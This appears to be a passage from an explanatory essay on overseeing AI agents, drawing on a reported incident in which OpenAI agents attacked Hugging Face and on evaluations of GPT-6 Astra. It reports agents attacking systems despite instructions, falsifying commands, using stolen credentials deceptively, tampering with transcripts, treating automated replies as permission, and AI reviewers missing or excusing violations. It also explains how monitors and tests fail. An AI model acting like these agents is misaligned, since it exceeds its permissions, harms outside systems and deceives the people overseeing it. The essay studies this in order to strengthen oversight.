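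One common method uses a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Researchers might train a probe to distinguish cases in which they know a model made a false statement from cases in which it made a true one. They could then run the probe on a delegate's work and examine the steps it flags. However, the probe may have learned to recognise something else that the false statements had in common, such as their subject. A probe that works on trivia questions could miss a false statement about an invoice.

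OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying only on written reasoning, according to Financial Express. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models during training, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, may show whether activation monitoring catches problems that transcripts miss. Until there is better evidence, an overseer could use it to choose which transcripts to read, but should not clear a delegate just because the monitoring found nothing. Transcripts do not contain activations, so an outside overseer would need the company to run the monitoring tools on the model or let outsiders do so.

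### Observation the AI cannot tell from ordinary running

Models often recognise when they are being tested. In a November 2026 study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, compared with 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined, according to Exame. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, named models' ability to recognise tests as the main limitation of its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about other settings.

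An overseer can avoid the problem by recording a delegate's ordinary work and deciding afterwards which parts to review, as fisheries agencies do with video. The delegate then can't tell during a task whether anyone will look at it. It may guess that someone could, but the hospital benefits if this makes it more careful on every task.

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so overseers still need tests. Identical copies of a model can make these tests more informative. For example, an overseer could take the record of a real task, stop it just before the delegate approves an invoice, and replace the invoice with a fraudulent one. Hundreds of copies could then continue from that point, none of them aware of the others' choices. If the model would approve the fraud in 1 run out of 200, 600 copies would give about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An inspector can't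 repeat a test on an engineer this way, because the engineer would remember the earlier attempts. The beginning of the task would be authentic, which may make the test harder to recognise. But everything the copies see afterwards would have to be simulated, and this could give the test away.

Replay also depends on the company keeping the model available. METR's investigators could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling the model was a sensible precaution in July, but it kept the investigators from testing how the agents would have acted in slightly different circumstances. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent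 root-cause investigations*. Running a copy on a computer with no outside connections might allow this at much less risk.

### Reviewers who can keep pace

Recording everything leaves the overseer with a lot to read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts contained nearly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

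The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the third visit, OpenAI let them use 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process a set of that size in under seven minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. METR thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

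The AI readers were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of the data for a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not find the falsified commands. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to trust much of it, and they expect that some errors remain. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

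The AI readers joined only after the attack had ended, and they made it possible to reconstruct most of it in six days. Semafor was therefore too harsh on them when it argued that the hope of using AI against rogue AI had met a real-world test and "came up short". One investigator wrote, in a post reproduced by The Code, that the team got a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning on important topics. The same investigator expected such work to become harder.

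Random sampling can reduce the reading enough for people to do some of it. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a fault, the chance that a random 3,000 include at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The reviewer also has to recognise it:

| Faults the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 3,000 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | About 3,000 |
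| 80% | 91% | About 3,700 |
| 50% | 78% | About 6,000 |
| 10% | 26% | About 30,000 |

A moderately careless reviewer can make up for missed faults by reading more transcripts, but reading more does not help with a kind of fault the reviewer never recognises.

Sampling is also unlikely to find a single disaster. If one transcript in a million records a catastrophic action, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Common faults are much easier to find. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If there were 30,000, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one from the 700 attackers. But someone would have had to read them quickly, because an agent found a way into Hugging Face early on 11 July and most of the agents using the board had joined the attack by that afternoon.

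Sampling also may not deter an AI system the way it deters a fishing skipper, who can lose money if a reviewer finds an unreported dolphin. The agents in the July test wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to see how they reached their answers. They kept cheating anyway, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. This observer effect made the evidence worse. Reviewing a delegate's work is therefore mainly useful for finding faults so that people can correct the model or stop using it.

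### Authority to stop the work

A reviewer who finds a fault in time still needs the power to stop the delegate. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, but OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July.

The agents did not alert a human either, although a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that it had no user to notify. Giving delegates an easy way to report other agents would remove that excuse, but an overseer should not take a lack of reports as reassurance, since the miners' hotline at Upper Big Branch received no calls for about four years.

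Requiring an AI delegate to ask before it takes a risky step works only if a person considers the request. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards for these tests, so they do not measure how often the public version would go ahead.

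Stopping every task that looks suspicious would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a delegate carries out 10,000 tasks a day, 10 of them faulty, and an automatic monitor catches 80% of the faulty tasks but also flags 2% of the sound ones. It would stop about 8 faulty tasks and 200 sound ones. At five minutes each, checking them would take over 17 hours of work a day. The hospital could instead hold only the flagged steps that are hard to undo, such as large payments, and review the rest later. It should also make sure that a delegate can stop safely, since a payroll run that halts halfway leaves some staff unpaid.

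The developer should not be the only one with the power to halt an AI system. OpenAI decided for itself to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause training of its most capable models. A hospital should be able to cancel its delegate's passwords and payment rights without asking the company that made the model. A public overseer could have the power to halt delegates that might harm outsiders, much as an offshore inspector can shut in a platform.

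### When AI systems do the watching

An AI reviewer can start each transcript with no memory of the previous one, so it need not grow fond of a delegate over several years, as a resident inspector might of a shift supervisor. It also has no career in the industry to think about. But if the same developer trained the reviewer and the delegate, they may share blind spots from the start, and rotating reviewers between sites would not help.

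OpenAI's investigators had reason to worry about this, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for them, had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. An examiner at JPMorgan made a similar mistake when he believed a manager's account over an audit report.

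METR saw no specific sign that the AI readers were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also did not compare them with another developer's model, so the errors could reflect general weaknesses of AI readers rather than a bias toward models like themselves.

AISI used a simulation to test how well one OpenAI model reviews another. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When AISI also gave it GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame. OpenAI's report on the model does not explain why or give the number of records. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the reviewer accepted. Other researchers have found cases in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught problems it had missed when it saw only the actions.

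A simple procedure might keep the benefit of reading the reasoning and avoid most of the harm. The reviewer would first judge the actions alone and record its verdict. It would then read the reasoning, and could flag more records but not withdraw a flag. In AISI's simulation, the reviewer would have missed at most 19% this way. The drawback is more false alarms, because an innocent explanation could no longer clear a flagged record without a human check.

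AISI warned that models from the same family may fail on the same cases. Two reviewers that each miss 19% of violations will both miss only about 4% if their errors are independent, but 19% if they miss exactly the same ones.

The overseen company can also restrict which models an overseer uses as reviewers. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the reasoning away from competitors, but AISI was in much the same position as FDA investigators who had to question workers through a drug plant's own translator.

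The overseer could instead use a reviewer from another developer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. For confidential transcripts, a company could let the overseer run a rival's model on a closed system that sends the rival no data. Rivals' models may still miss some of the same problems, because developers use similar methods and much of the same public text.

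Overseers could measure these blind spots the way fisheries researchers tested video reviewers with dummy seabirds. They would mix transcripts with known faults in with ordinary ones, then compare how many faults each AI reviewer caught in the work of its own developer's delegates and in the work of other developers' delegates. This would test reviewers only on faults somebody had already thought of, and AISI calls the detection of new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. So people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that no AI reviewer flagged.
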